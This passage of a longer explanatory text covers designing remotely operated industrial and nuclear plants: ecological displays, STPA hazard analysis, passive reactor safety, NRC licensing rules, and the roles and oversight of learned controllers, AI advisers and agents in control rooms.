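Companies are already designing plants for remote operation without waiting for an experiment like that one. They can choose from several remedies for different causes of the understanding gap. A clearer display helps an operator who has the right readings but can't interpret them. It helps much less if the operator hasn't controlled the plant by hand for five years.

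### Displays that show the physics

A typical control room screen shows each reading next to a drawing of the tank or pipe it comes from. Operators have to remember how the readings constrain one another, such as how a tank's inflow and outflow determine whether its level rises or falls. Ecological interface design, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out in 1992, shows these constraints on the screen. The designer describes the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through its mass and energy balances, down to individual pumps and valves. The designer then draws the important relationships as shapes that look wrong when those relationships no longer hold.

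For a tank, the screen might show a bar for inflow above a bar for outflow, with a line joining their ends. A vertical line means the level should be steady, and a sloping line means it should be rising or falling. With the hidden leak in the earlier example, the line would slope but the level would stay steady, which would mean water was going somewhere else or an instrument was wrong. An operator could notice this long before the level alarm sounded.

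In the 1990s, Klaus Christoffersen, Christopher Hunter and Vicente had six people control a simulated plant with two heated reservoirs almost every working day for six months. Three used a conventional screen that showed the state of the equipment, and three used an ecological display that also showed the mass and energy balances. On normal runs, the two groups took about the same time on average, but the group with the conventional screen was less consistent and occasionally took much longer than usual, even after months of practice. The group with the ecological display was also better at detecting and diagnosing faults. The researchers warned that people who reacted to the shapes on the display without thinking about what they meant could end up with shallow knowledge and perform poorly.

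Six people are too few to settle much, but a later experiment used licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator. Catherine Burns and colleagues, including Jamieson and Skraaning, reported in 2008 that ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while the operators were still detecting the problem. The displays made no clear difference when a procedure covered the event. The gain without a procedure is encouraging because that is when operators most need help, although better awareness does not guarantee a better outcome.

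The main drawbacks of an ecological display are that it requires an analysis of the plant and extra instruments. The display calculates some quantities from others, so one bad sensor can distort several shapes on the screen. Using a simulated pasteurising plant, Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found in 2004 that diagnosis with an ecological display could suffer when the plant had only the minimum set of sensors.

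The physics also doesn't tell an operator what the controller is about to do. A display can add the controller's target, how much capacity it has left and when it will run out. Ten minutes into the leak, the valve was delivering 7 of a possible 10 litres per second, and the flow was rising by 0.1 litre per second each minute. The display could therefore predict that the valve would be fully open in

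(10 − 7) ÷ 0.1 = 30 minutes

On Flight 006, a similar display could have warned the crew that the autopilot had turned the wheel 20 degrees out of a possible 23. The wheel was at that angle 100 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot.

### Feeling what the controller does

Some designers use touch to tell operators what the automation is doing while they are looking at something else. A motor moves the operator's control as the automation acts, so an operator holding it can feel each correction and resist it. The wheel on Flight 006 did move, but the captain was not holding it. Goertz's mechanical arms also gave operators feedback through touch, but it came from the material they were handling.

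In 2005, Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie tested an automatic system that helped 11 people follow a lane in a driving simulator by turning the steering wheel under their hands. With its help, they followed the lane at least 30% more accurately and needed to look at the road 29% less. In another test, they responded to a second task 18 milliseconds sooner, which is too little to matter in a control room.

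People can come to depend on this help too. Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues tested several kinds of steering guidance on 32 drivers in 2015. Strong continuous guidance kept drivers close to the centre of the lane, but they steered less accurately just after it stopped.

Distance makes touch feedback harder to use. A force that reaches the operator's hand half a second late reflects conditions that have already changed. The force moves the hand, that movement is sent back to the machine, and the delay can make the loop unstable, as it did for the remote steering controller. Touch feedback also suits a vehicle, crane or ship better than a refinery, where a supervisor may oversee a hundred control loops and has no single control to hold.

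### Making failures visible

Many industrial instruments send their readings as an electric current, with 4 milliamps for the lowest value and 20 for the highest. If the wire to a tank's level gauge is cut, it carries no current, so the control system can report a fault instead of an empty tank. This costs almost nothing, but it does not detect a stuck float, because the gauge keeps sending a normal current.

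Preventing other failures requires a sensor in the right place. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required reactors to have a direct indication of whether relief valves were open. Its newest licensing rules, Part 53, also call for direct indication of whether safety equipment can do its job and automatic indication when a safety system is bypassed, according to the NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026). On BHP's ore train, a countdown on the driver's screen, starting when the cable parted, would have shown the driver the 60-minute limit.

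Equipment that normally sits idle is more difficult, because an emergency valve can be stuck for months before anyone needs it. Suppose it sticks λ times a year on average and staff test it every T years. A failure then goes unnoticed for about half the interval between tests, so the chance that the valve is stuck when someone needs it is roughly

λ × T ÷ 2

If the valve sticks once in 50 years and staff test it annually, the chance is 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1%. Many shutdown valves can also make a partial test movement without stopping the flow. If a monthly partial test finds 60% of failures, the chance falls to

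(0.6 × 0.02 × 1/12 ÷ 2) + (0.4 × 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2) = 0.45%

A remote operator can test a valve by partly closing it, without sending anyone to the site. But the test occasionally closes the valve completely and interrupts production. Extra sensors also raise false alarms, and an operator can handle only one alarm every ten minutes.

### Practice on simulators

A simulator lets operators practise tasks they rarely perform on the real plant. American reactor operators typically spend about one week in six in training, much of it in a replica of their control room. The need for this practice will grow as plants become more automated. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026), NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green expect operators to have trouble keeping skills they seldom use, and call for regular training with realistic simulation and practice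 scenarios.

Practice can prepare people better for training exercises than for real emergencies. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they were required to practise regularly. The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Their repeated practice had not included recognising when to use each response.

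Less predictable training seems to help. In a 2018 study, Annemarie Landman and colleagues trained 20 airline pilots, half with varied and unpredictable scenarios and half with predictable ones. The first group then did better in a surprise test. The study was small and covered only flying, but control rooms could easily copy the method by hiding the subject of each session and varying the order and combination of faults.

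A simulator runs on a process model built by its designers, so it cannot reproduce a fault they do not know about. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the simulator used to train the plant's operators could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, according to the President's Commission, so the operators had never seen in training the combination that misled them.

Trainers can still prepare people for some of the uncertainty. They can make an instrument fail without warning, cut the connection to a site, or set a problem that no procedure covers. Operators then practise checking their explanation against independent readings. That general skill might have helped at Marshall, where staff kept explaining away a missing volume of oil.

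### Looking for unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies Leveson's theory of accidents to find hazards before an accident happens. Analysts list the outcomes they want to avoid and draw a diagram of who controls what and which readings each controller receives. For every command, they ask how it could be dangerous if it is missing, unwanted, badly timed, or stopped too soon or too late. They then look for causes, such as a wrong process model.

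The table applies these questions, as an illustration, to an operator who can remotely close a valve on an oil pipeline.

| "Close" command | Dangerous when | Wrong belief that could cause it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The pipe has ruptured | Low pressure comes from a vapour gap | Compare oil in and out; stop the pumps at a set shortfall |
| Given | The upstream pumps are running | The pumps have stopped | Stop the pumps before the valve can close |
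| Given too late | Oil is already escaping | Old readings on the screen are current | Show the age of readings; let the valve close itself |
| Stopped too soon | The valve is only partly closed | Sending the command has closed the valve | Show the valve's measured position |

The second row matters because stopping a column of oil suddenly raises its pressure. The rise is approximately the oil's density times the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe times the change in the oil's speed:

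860 kg/m³ × 1,000 m/s × 2 m/s ≈ 1.7 million pascals

That is about 17 times atmospheric pressure, added to the existing pressure. The remedy in the third row could therefore cause the accident in the second if the valve closed itself quickly while the pumps were running. An analyst who lists both can see the conflict and make the valve close slowly, or connect it to the pumps.

STPA can find dangers that arise without any part breaking. For BHP's electronic brakes, its last question would be what happens if the command to brake ends too soon, which might have led someone to discover the battery shutdown. Unlike formal mode analysis, though, STPA relies on people to think of the right causes and does not search every combination automatically.

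In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas report that in several comparisons STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. In some cases the analysts did not know about a past accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. Leveson and Thomas have an interest in the method's success, and a longer list of scenarios does not prove that a plant will have fewer accidents. STPA also gives no probabilities, so engineers need another way to prioritize its findings. It mainly takes the time of people who know the plant, which costs little compared with changing the brakes on a fleet of trains.

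### Plants that cool and shut themselves down

All of these remedies rely on an operator to notice a problem and respond in time. The alternative is to design the plant so that it stays safe without anyone taking over. Developers of small nuclear reactors have taken this idea furthest.

A reactor has to do two things in an emergency: stop the chain reaction and get rid of the remaining heat. In many designs, the chain reaction weakens by itself as the fuel gets hotter. Hot uranium absorbs more neutrons without splitting, and as the core expands, more neutrons escape. Engineers write this as

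change in reactivity = α × change in temperature

Reactivity measures whether the chain reaction is growing or dying out. If α, the change in reactivity per degree of temperature rise, is negative, overheating reduces the power without a sensor, a computer or a command.

Radioactive material in the fuel continues to produce heat after the chain reaction stops. A common approximation for this decay heat, as a fraction of the earlier power, is

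0.0622 × (t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2)

where t is the time since shutdown and T is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After a year of operation, the fraction is about 1% an hour after shutdown and 0.4% after a day. A large reactor producing 3,000 megawatts of heat would still produce about 30 megawatts after an hour, which usually requires pumps and plenty of water. A 10-megawatt microreactor would produce about 100 kilowatts.

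Small reactors also lose heat more easily for their size. Halving every dimension of a core cuts its volume to an eighth but its surface only to a quarter, so each square metre of surface has half as much heat to shed. In some designs, heat passes through the vessel wall to air, which rises through a duct and draws in cooler air behind it.

Tests on real reactors support these principles. On 3 April 1986, engineers at EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho, disabled its automatic shutdown and cut power to the main coolant pumps while it was running at full power. The reactor heated up, its power fell and it suffered no damage. They repeated the test the same day, this time cutting off heat removal instead of pump power. In 2023, engineers at Shidao Bay in China cut the active cooling to two gas-cooled reactors, each producing 200 megawatts of heat, and both cooled naturally.

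Passive cooling has the great advantage of working without a diagnosis. A duct carries heat away whether the pumps stopped because of a storm, a software fault or an operator's mistake. In Ashby's terms, one response covers many disturbances, including some that nobody has thought of. But it depends on the plant's physical condition, so a blocked duct or a flood could stop it from working. A reactor that has stopped because of its own heat may also restart as it cools, so a person or a machine eventually has to insert the control rods.

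Operators can still misjudge the state of passive equipment that has valves. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had a condenser that could cool the reactor without pumps or electric power, as steam rose into it, turned to water and flowed back. When the tsunami cut the power on 11 March 2011, the loss apparently made the control circuits close the condenser's valves, and the indicators that showed whether the valves were open went dark. Staff at the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that the condenser was working. Nobody on the shift had used it in a real event before.

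### Self-reliant and interaction-dependent reactors

Part 53, a new set of American licensing rules, classifies reactors by whether operators have to act to limit the consequences of an accident. They have to take some action at an interaction-dependent-mitigation facility, while the plant's own systems and physical properties are enough at a self-reliant-mitigation facility. The NRC approved Part 53 in March 2026, and it took effect in April. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes it as a voluntary alternative to the older licensing rules.

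The classification affects who may operate the plant. Self-reliant plants can use operators under a general licence, which covers everyone who meets the rule's conditions, while other plants need operators whom the NRC has licensed individually. The classification also affects how much human factors work a developer has to do, according to Morrow and Hughes Green.

Operators may still need to understand a self-reliant plant. The developer shows self-reliance by analysing a set of accidents, so the conclusion depends on which accidents are included and on the analysis being right. The version of the rule that the NRC proposed in 2024 also required that credible human errors could not disable the features a self-reliant plant relies on. This matters because operators at Three Mile Island turned down an automatic system that was doing what the reactor needed. A plant that is safe without its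 operators may also need them to keep it running. If they misread a fault and shut down a remote town's only reactor in winter, the cold could put people in danger.

Part 53 still requires the design of both kinds of plant to reflect "state-of-the-art human factors principles" wherever people support safety or emergency functions, but the amount of review varies. Under the NRC guidance, reviewers first describe how the company will run the plant. They then choose the aspects most likely to cause trouble, decide which of the developer's studies to examine, and select the standards to apply. This lets them spend less time on a simple reactor and more on an unusual staffing plan, but they risk overlooking difficult parts because they must identify them before examining them.

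### The proposal for microreactors

The NRC has proposed another set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similar risks. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains the two main tests a reactor must meet to qualify. An accident must not expose a person at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, roughly what an average American receives from natural sources in three years. The reactor must also contain no more than 10 tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. The proposal does not define a microreactor by its power.

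Developers can pass the first test by analysing the worst accident they consider credible, or by assuming a hypothetical accident at least as bad as any real one. The second approach does not require them to list every way the accident might start, so it is less vulnerable to an unforeseen combination of faults. The fuel limit adds protection in case the analysis is wrong, because a small reactor has less material to release.

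The NRC and industry estimate that the rule would save between $3.76 billion and $11.84 billion, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Unveils Part 57*, and reviews could take as little as six months to a year. Developers could seek approval for fleets of identical reactors, which are cheaper to review but share any mistake in the design, software or training.

Part 57 is still a proposal. The NRC published it on 1 May 2026 and accepted comments until 15 June, including answers to its questions about remote and autonomous operation. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives 26 January 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

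The NRC is taking on this work while losing staff. In May, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the departing staff were the most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more jobs. These losses matter because a system that lets reviewers decide what to look at relies heavily on their experience.

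### Why developers want fewer people on site

Developers hope to put small reactors at mines, oil fields and isolated communities that now burn expensive imported fuel. The cost of keeping highly trained staff at these sites could make the business unviable, according to *Proposed Operation Levels for Remotely Operated Nuclear Reactors*. Idaho National Laboratory's *Proposed Classifications of Remote Operations for Nuclear Reactors* reports that some developers consider remote operation essential to their plans.

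By a rough calculation, operators cost far more per megawatt-hour at a small reactor than at a large one. The older American rules require at least four licensed operators on shift at a single running reactor. Filling one position around the clock takes about five people, so the plant needs 20. If each costs $200,000 a year, the total is $4 million. A large plant that produces 1,000 megawatts of electricity for 90% of the year generates 7.9 million megawatt-hours, so its operators cost about 50 cents per megawatt-hour. For a 5-megawatt microreactor, the same crew costs about $100 per megawatt-hour. If one crew supervises ten microreactors, the cost falls to about $10.

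The figures are illustrative and leave out security guards, maintenance staff and communications, but the difference is too large for more accurate numbers to remove. The NRC expects to have to consider alternatives to the minimum crew, and its *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026) includes these among the new regulatory questions. Developers also argue on safety grounds that if a reactor does not need its operators to limit an accident, there is little reason to require as many as at a reactor that does.

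Specialists in human factors mostly question whether anyone has shown that the smaller crews will be enough. Sweden's nuclear safety regulator, SSM (2026), says in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* that there is no reliable operating experience yet to support the assumption that small reactors need fewer operators. The HFES, an American society of human factors specialists, wants regulators at least to keep their existing rules on control room design, training, licensing and fitness for duty. But it supported the proposed Part 53, so it does not object to changing the rules for new kinds of plant.

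### Operating reactors from somewhere else

The NRC's list of *Research Information Letters* (2026) includes one on remote operation, dated 13 April 2026, and one on autonomous operation, dated 1 May. According to Morrow and Hughes Green, the first identifies the main human factors challenges as a basis for future guidance, and the second defines autonomy and considers what guidance reviewers will need as reactors become more autonomous. Neither letter is a rule. The NRC psychologists discuss the main difficulties in their article and in the earlier paper by Hughes Green and colleagues.

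Remote reactors would depend heavily on their communication links, which Morrow and Hughes Green say have to work during accidents and cyberattacks. They also say designers have to plan for periods of poor connection. A link that works 99.9% of the time is out for almost nine hours a year. With a second, independent link of the same quality, both would be out together for about 32 seconds a year. But if 5% of the outages affect both links, perhaps because they share a cable or a power supply, the site would be cut off for about 26 minutes a year. Removing shared causes of failure would therefore help far more than improving either link.

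The designer also has to decide what the reactor does when it loses contact. It can shut down, which is safe for the reactor but cuts off its customers, or keep running with nobody watching. A compromise is to keep running for a fixed time and then shut down. Staff at both ends would need to know this time limit, whereas the driver of BHP's train was unaware of a similar one.

One crew may also run several reactors, perhaps at different sites. Hughes Green and colleagues note that research on remote air traffic control and shipping found serious workload problems when operators looked after several places at once. Suppose an operator supervises ten reactors, each of which needs attention for half an hour once every 20 hours on average. The operator is busy only a quarter of the time, which sounds comfortable. But if problems arise independently, the chance that another reactor will need attention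 before the operator has finished with the first is

1 − e^(−9 × 0.5 ÷ 20) ≈ 20%

A storm, a network failure or a faulty software update could affect all ten at once. K&L Gates says that the risk assessment under Part 53 should cover effects on several reactor modules, but a small crew covering several sites also needs a plan for which reactor to deal with first.

Operators may also act on the wrong reactor or misremember one reactor's state as another's. Identical screens make it easier to move between reactors but harder to notice which one is on display. Hughes Green and colleagues want consistent screens that still make the important differences clear. A second person or a local check could confirm risky commands, though this would reduce the savings in staff.

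Authority is simplest when everyone who can control the reactor is in one room. Hughes Green and colleagues describe three other arrangements:

- An outside centre monitors the reactor while a crew on site controls it.
- An outside centre controls the reactor, but a complete control room on site can take over.
- An outside centre controls the reactor, and the site has only limited controls, perhaps a shutdown panel.

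Even monitoring can make it unclear who is responsible if experts at the centre start recommending actions or a supervisor there orders them. With two complete control rooms, staff need a reliable way to confirm who has control, and small differences in colours or terms could mislead the crew taking over about the state of the plant. The last arrangement avoids most handovers but may leave nobody at the site to check a doubtful reading. Morrow and Hughes Green warn that people may hesitate or take conflicting actions when authority is unclear. The launch that destroyed the F/A-18 happened after an officer at another headquarters gave an order without realising what it would do.

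Greater autonomy would not necessarily make the operator's job easier. Morrow and Hughes Green distinguish a reactor whose operator can do little more than shut it down from one whose operator may still have to intervene in unexpected conditions. Shutting a reactor down takes a dependable button, a working link and a clear reason to act, but an operator who may have to intervene must understand the automation well enough to correct it, perhaps after years without doing so. A reactor that may need such intervention could be more automated than today's plants and still leave its operators with all the problems Bainbridge described.

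A developer could test the case for smaller crews in stages. At first, operators on site could run the plant while staff at a remote centre only monitored it, and the developer could record how often the remote staff would have made the right decision with the information they had. It could then transfer control to the centre while keeping a crew at the plant, and have staff practise handovers and responses to lost connections and simultaneous faults. Such a trial would cost the developer some of its early savings, and rare faults might not occur during it. But it would begin to supply the operating experience that SSM found missing, while people were still on site to check instruments directly.

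## AI controllers and advisers in control rooms

Companies that want fewer people at remote sites also have a reason to give software more of the operators' work. Conventional automation follows rules written by engineers. In machine learning, a program instead adjusts a large set of numbers until its output fits examples or scores well in a simulator. Software built this way has three roles in industrial control. A learned controller moves actuators itself. An adviser recommends actions to an operator, who decides whether to take them. An agent receives a request in ordinary language and carries it out through several steps in the control system.

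### Learned controllers

Some of the best-documented learned controllers run fusion experiments. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes it unstable, so a small movement up or down grows exponentially unless a control loop pushes the plasma back. At EXL-50U, a tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN, 38% of 251 runs ended in a sudden loss of the plasma, and vertical movement caused 77% of those losses.

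Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, trained a controller for this loop by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for each. At every step, the program received the plasma's distance from the centre line, Z, and chose a coil voltage between −180 and 180 volts. Its score was

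|previous Z| − |new Z|

so it gained points when the plasma moved towards the centre and lost them when it moved away. After 100,000 steps, the researchers froze the controller's numbers and connected it to the real machine.

The learned controller set the voltage without anyone's approval, but only during a short window, which lasted 200 milliseconds in one run. The usual controller ran before and after. In more than ten runs, the plasma stayed stable throughout the window. For seven of them, the team compared the last 100 milliseconds under the usual controller with the first 100 under the learned one. The average error was mostly 1 to 5 millimetres with both, and the learned controller used less voltage in all seven. The usual controller always went first, so a change in the plasma could explain part of the difference, although the team chose periods with similar conditions.

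In one run, the same controller kept operating while the plasma current was falling. The plasma drifted away from the centre and its swings grew. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the plasma and the model.

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a common framework for learned controllers on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. One controller sets the power of the particle beams and microwaves that heat the plasma, within fixed limits. The framework sends no command if an essential reading is missing or too old. If two controllers request different settings for the same actuator, it sends no command and notifies the operators. The team acknowledges that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action, and suggests a prepared shutdown sequence as a future default.

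*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) describes another test at DIII-D. The controller adjusted several actuators sensibly when the target for the plasma's rotation changed, but the rotation stayed off target by a consistent amount.

Learned controllers also directly run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the supplier, Yokogawa, trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Cook (2025) reports that the unit has since used 10–15% less steam and amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power. These figures come from the companies, which were still evaluating the system when they announced it. The figures also describe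 normal production, so they do not show how the controllers would behave during a fault.

Grid operators have been slower to adopt learned controllers. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) describes their real-world use as limited and says that ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score without guaranteeing that the controller avoids catastrophic actions. Rare disturbances are a particular problem because training may not include them. If a dangerous combination of events occurs on average once in 10,000 simulated days and training covers 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that training will not include it.

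### Rules that nobody wrote down

The usual controller at EXL-50U follows a standard formula:

voltage = a × error + b × accumulated error + c × rate of change of the error

An engineer can read the three gains, a, b and c, and use a model of the machine to calculate how much delay the loop can tolerate, as in the earlier example of the remote vehicle. The learned controller is a network with four layers of 256 units and roughly 200,000 adjustable numbers. None of these numbers means much by itself, so engineers learn what the network does mainly by testing it. They found the lower voltage this way, because the training score did not include voltage.

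This controller is still fairly easy to understand because its output depends only on the plasma's position, so an engineer could plot the voltage for every position. The heating controller at DIII-D receives whole profiles of the plasma's temperature and magnetic field, which have far too many combinations to plot.

Rushby's search for mode confusion is also harder with a learned controller, because the search requires the machine's actual rules. BHP's staff could have found the 60-minute brake shutdown in a published standard. A learned controller might change its behaviour just as sharply at some threshold, but staff could not look that threshold up in any document.

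Testing can put a limit on the chance of failure. If a controller fails in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A controller that fails in about 26% of runs still has a 5% chance of succeeding ten times in a row, so ten successes don't rule out a failure rate of one in four. To show with 95% confidence that the controller fails less than once in 1,000 runs, engineers would need about 3,000 successes without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests, and at EXL-50U the conditions while the plasma current was falling differed from those before.

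Written rules can fail in unfamiliar conditions too. Xing and colleagues also designed a conventional controller from a simplified model of one run and simulated it on another. It kept a large error and never settled, while the learned controller settled within 10 milliseconds. But the conventional controller's formula had no term for accumulated error, and the simulated plasma settled once the team added one. Engineers can diagnose that kind of problem much more easily by reading a formula than by examining a network.

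One compromise is to put a separate check between the learned controller and the equipment. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* proposes a check for grids that blocks any action that would break an operating limit, regardless of how the controller learned to choose it. Engineers can inspect this check as they would any other protection system. But it needs a correct model of the grid, and in August 2003 the regional coordinator's map showed some lines incorrectly.

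Limiting each command does not guarantee a good result either. The coil voltage at EXL-50U stayed within its limits while the plasma drifted. In Spain, operators took a series of reasonable steps that together used up the voltage margin.

Another compromise is to use a learned program for prediction and a written rule to choose the response. At DIII-D, one program estimates the chance that a type of instability will develop. When the estimate passes 10%, a rule redirects one microwave source to suppress the instability, and at 20% it redirects another. Operators know exactly how the machine will respond to each estimate, although the estimate itself may be wrong.

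Like the autopilot on Flight 006, a learned controller can compensate for a growing problem until it reaches the limit of what it can correct. Its operator also has to know whether current conditions resemble the training data. Some departures are easy to detect. At EXL-50U, for example, a rule could return control to the usual controller as soon as the plasma current starts to fall. An unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings is harder to recognise, and the operator may not notice it until the controller performs badly.

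### An adviser during an alarm flood

An adviser leaves the actuators to the operator, so bad advice causes harm only if someone follows it. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI adviser on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the 92 participants were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. The analysis used results from 87 of them.

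The researchers divided the participants into four groups, each with one more kind of support than the last. The first had an ordinary alarm list and paper procedures. The second had an alarm system that filtered out less important alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth also had the AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, described their likely consequences and gave a short list of steps suited to the situation.

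Every participant faced three faults. A pressure controller failed in one, and the main nitrogen supply failed in another. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and participants had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes until a field worker could repair the cooling. The table shows the main statistically significant changes as the researchers added each kind of support.

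| Support added | Two simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm filtering | Fewer alarms in one | Fewer errors; reactor kept stable for longer; less accurate settings |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response in one | Fewer alarms acknowledged |
| AI adviser | Faster reaction and recovery, fewer alarms and better overall performance in both | More alarms acknowledged |

The adviser clearly helped with the simpler faults. During the alarm flood, when operators most need help, it made no significant difference to errors or to how long the reactor stayed stable. Filtering the alarms, which companies can do without AI, helped more.

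The flood result is uncertain, though. The two groups compared to measure the adviser's effect had only 21 people each, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The flood also involved a different task, which may have suited the adviser less. The team ran more than 30 statistical tests for each comparison, so one or two results would probably look significant by chance. The lower error rate with filtered alarms could be one of these, because it was only just significant. The adviser's effects on reaction and recovery times were much too strong to dismiss as chance.

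The published scenarios describe failures in the plant, but none appears to include wrong advice from the adviser. The trial therefore shows that good advice can speed up a response, but not whether people would notice bad advice. Wickens and colleagues made the same objection to the Norwegian reactor experiment.

### Explanations in plain language

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also explain what a plant is doing. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes an assistant, built on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that received 31 measurements from a laboratory rig imitating a small reactor. When the rig showed zero power despite a voltage and a current, the assistant explained that the control rods were fully inserted and that the equipment had not failed.

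Such an explanation could save time for an operator who would otherwise have to work it out from 31 separate numbers. But this is a single example from a test rig, and a clear explanation can still be wrong. At Marshall, the analyst had a clear explanation of why the leak alarm was false, but the leak was real. An adviser would be more useful if it also predicted what should happen next, such as when a vapour gap should be full, so that the operator could test the explanation.

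### An agent at a particle accelerator

The clearest documented case of AI agents in a control room comes from a particle accelerator, the Advanced Light Source in California, which produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. A wrong setting can damage equipment or interrupt the beam, and an interruption usually stops every experiment for at least half an hour. The control system has more than 230,000 readings and settings, and staff often have to write their own scripts for unusual tests.

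*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent based on language models that carries out such experiments. In its example, a user asked in a few sentences for a test of the adjustable magnets that generate the X-rays. The agent had to find the range of each magnet's gap over the past three days, move each magnet through that range and back, and measure the beam at every step. It wrote a plan, found the right settings, retrieved the records, wrote and ran the scripts, and plotted the results.

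The agent could read and analyse data by itself, but an operator had to approve anything that would change a setting. Operators could also inspect the plan and the code first. The software lets a facility list the settings an agent may change and the range allowed for each.

Preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. The measurements still took about an hour, so if preparation had previously taken four hours, the whole job would have shrunk from five hours to a little over one. But Hellert and colleagues report a single task and no error rate, so their paper does not show how often an operator would have to reject a plan.

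*Lightfall* (2026) describes a similar agent that ran a scan on real X-ray equipment on 19 May 2026. The agent requires approval only before high-stakes actions, and the software logs everything the agent does. The systems that protect people and equipment are separate from the agent and block unsafe commands from any source, including a human operator.

That separation matters because approval alone is a weak safeguard. A tired operator can approve a script after reading very little of it, or misunderstand what the action will do, as happened before the F/A-18 was shot down. Operators would find it easier to check a short list of the settings that will change, with the highest and lowest value of each, than to look for a mistake in code.

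### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and override it or stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware that they may rely on the system too much. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. An AI adviser that only helps a grid company plan maintenance would probably not count as high-risk.

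The duty does not apply yet. The EU had planned to enforce it from August 2026, but gave final approval to a delay on 29 June. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* now gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* lists critical infrastructure among the areas with the December 2027 date.

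If an operator switches off an adviser, the plant carries on as before, but if they switch off a learned controller that is holding a plasma in place, another controller has to take over within milliseconds. A company therefore needs a tested fallback as well as a stop button to shut down a learned controller safely.

Johnsen and Park (2025), in *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, prefer the goal of "meaningful human control" to oversight, which they consider too narrow. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. They define it as people's ability to control a whole system, including its technology and organisation, well enough to avoid accidents, given what people can and cannot do. A stop button does not give operators this control if they have too many alarms to notice the problem or lack the training to recognise it.

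In a crisis, a person can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly. The ten-minute figure comes from accidents, interviews and earlier research rather than a new experiment, but it matches the estimate behind the alarm guidelines. A company could use it as a simple test: if a process can cause serious harm in less than ten minutes, a person watching the AI is unlikely to be an adequate safeguard.

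Meaningful human control covers design, staffing, training, workload and learning from accidents, which is so broad that a regulator could struggle to say whether a particular control room has it. Requiring a demonstration would make the concept more precise. For example, a company might have to show in a simulator that its operators notice and recover in time when an AI system gives wrong advice or stops working.

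### Is there a human in the loop?

Companies often answer worries about AI by promising to keep a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the phrase misleads people about systems that make decisions. They distinguish being part of a control loop from the everyday sense of "in the loop", which is being kept informed. A program that assesses loan applications has no control loop for a person to be in. Calling its reviewer a "human in the loop" implies a degree of control that the reviewer may not have.

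Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks. When the AI was better than the people, adding a person tended to make the result worse. This fits Bainbridge's doubt that anyone can check a better decision-maker in real time. But people generally did better with AI than without it, so the results are not a reason to deny operators an AI adviser.

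Industrial controllers have real loops, and Wilson and colleagues use Sheridan's diagram of supervisory control as an example of a person who is in one. Their objection to the loop metaphor therefore does not apply directly to control rooms, but their practical questions still do. They ask what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening makes any difference. The table applies these questions to three of the systems.

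| System | What it does without approval | What a person decides | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller at EXL-50U | Sets the coil voltage | The voltage limits and takeover window | Before the run |
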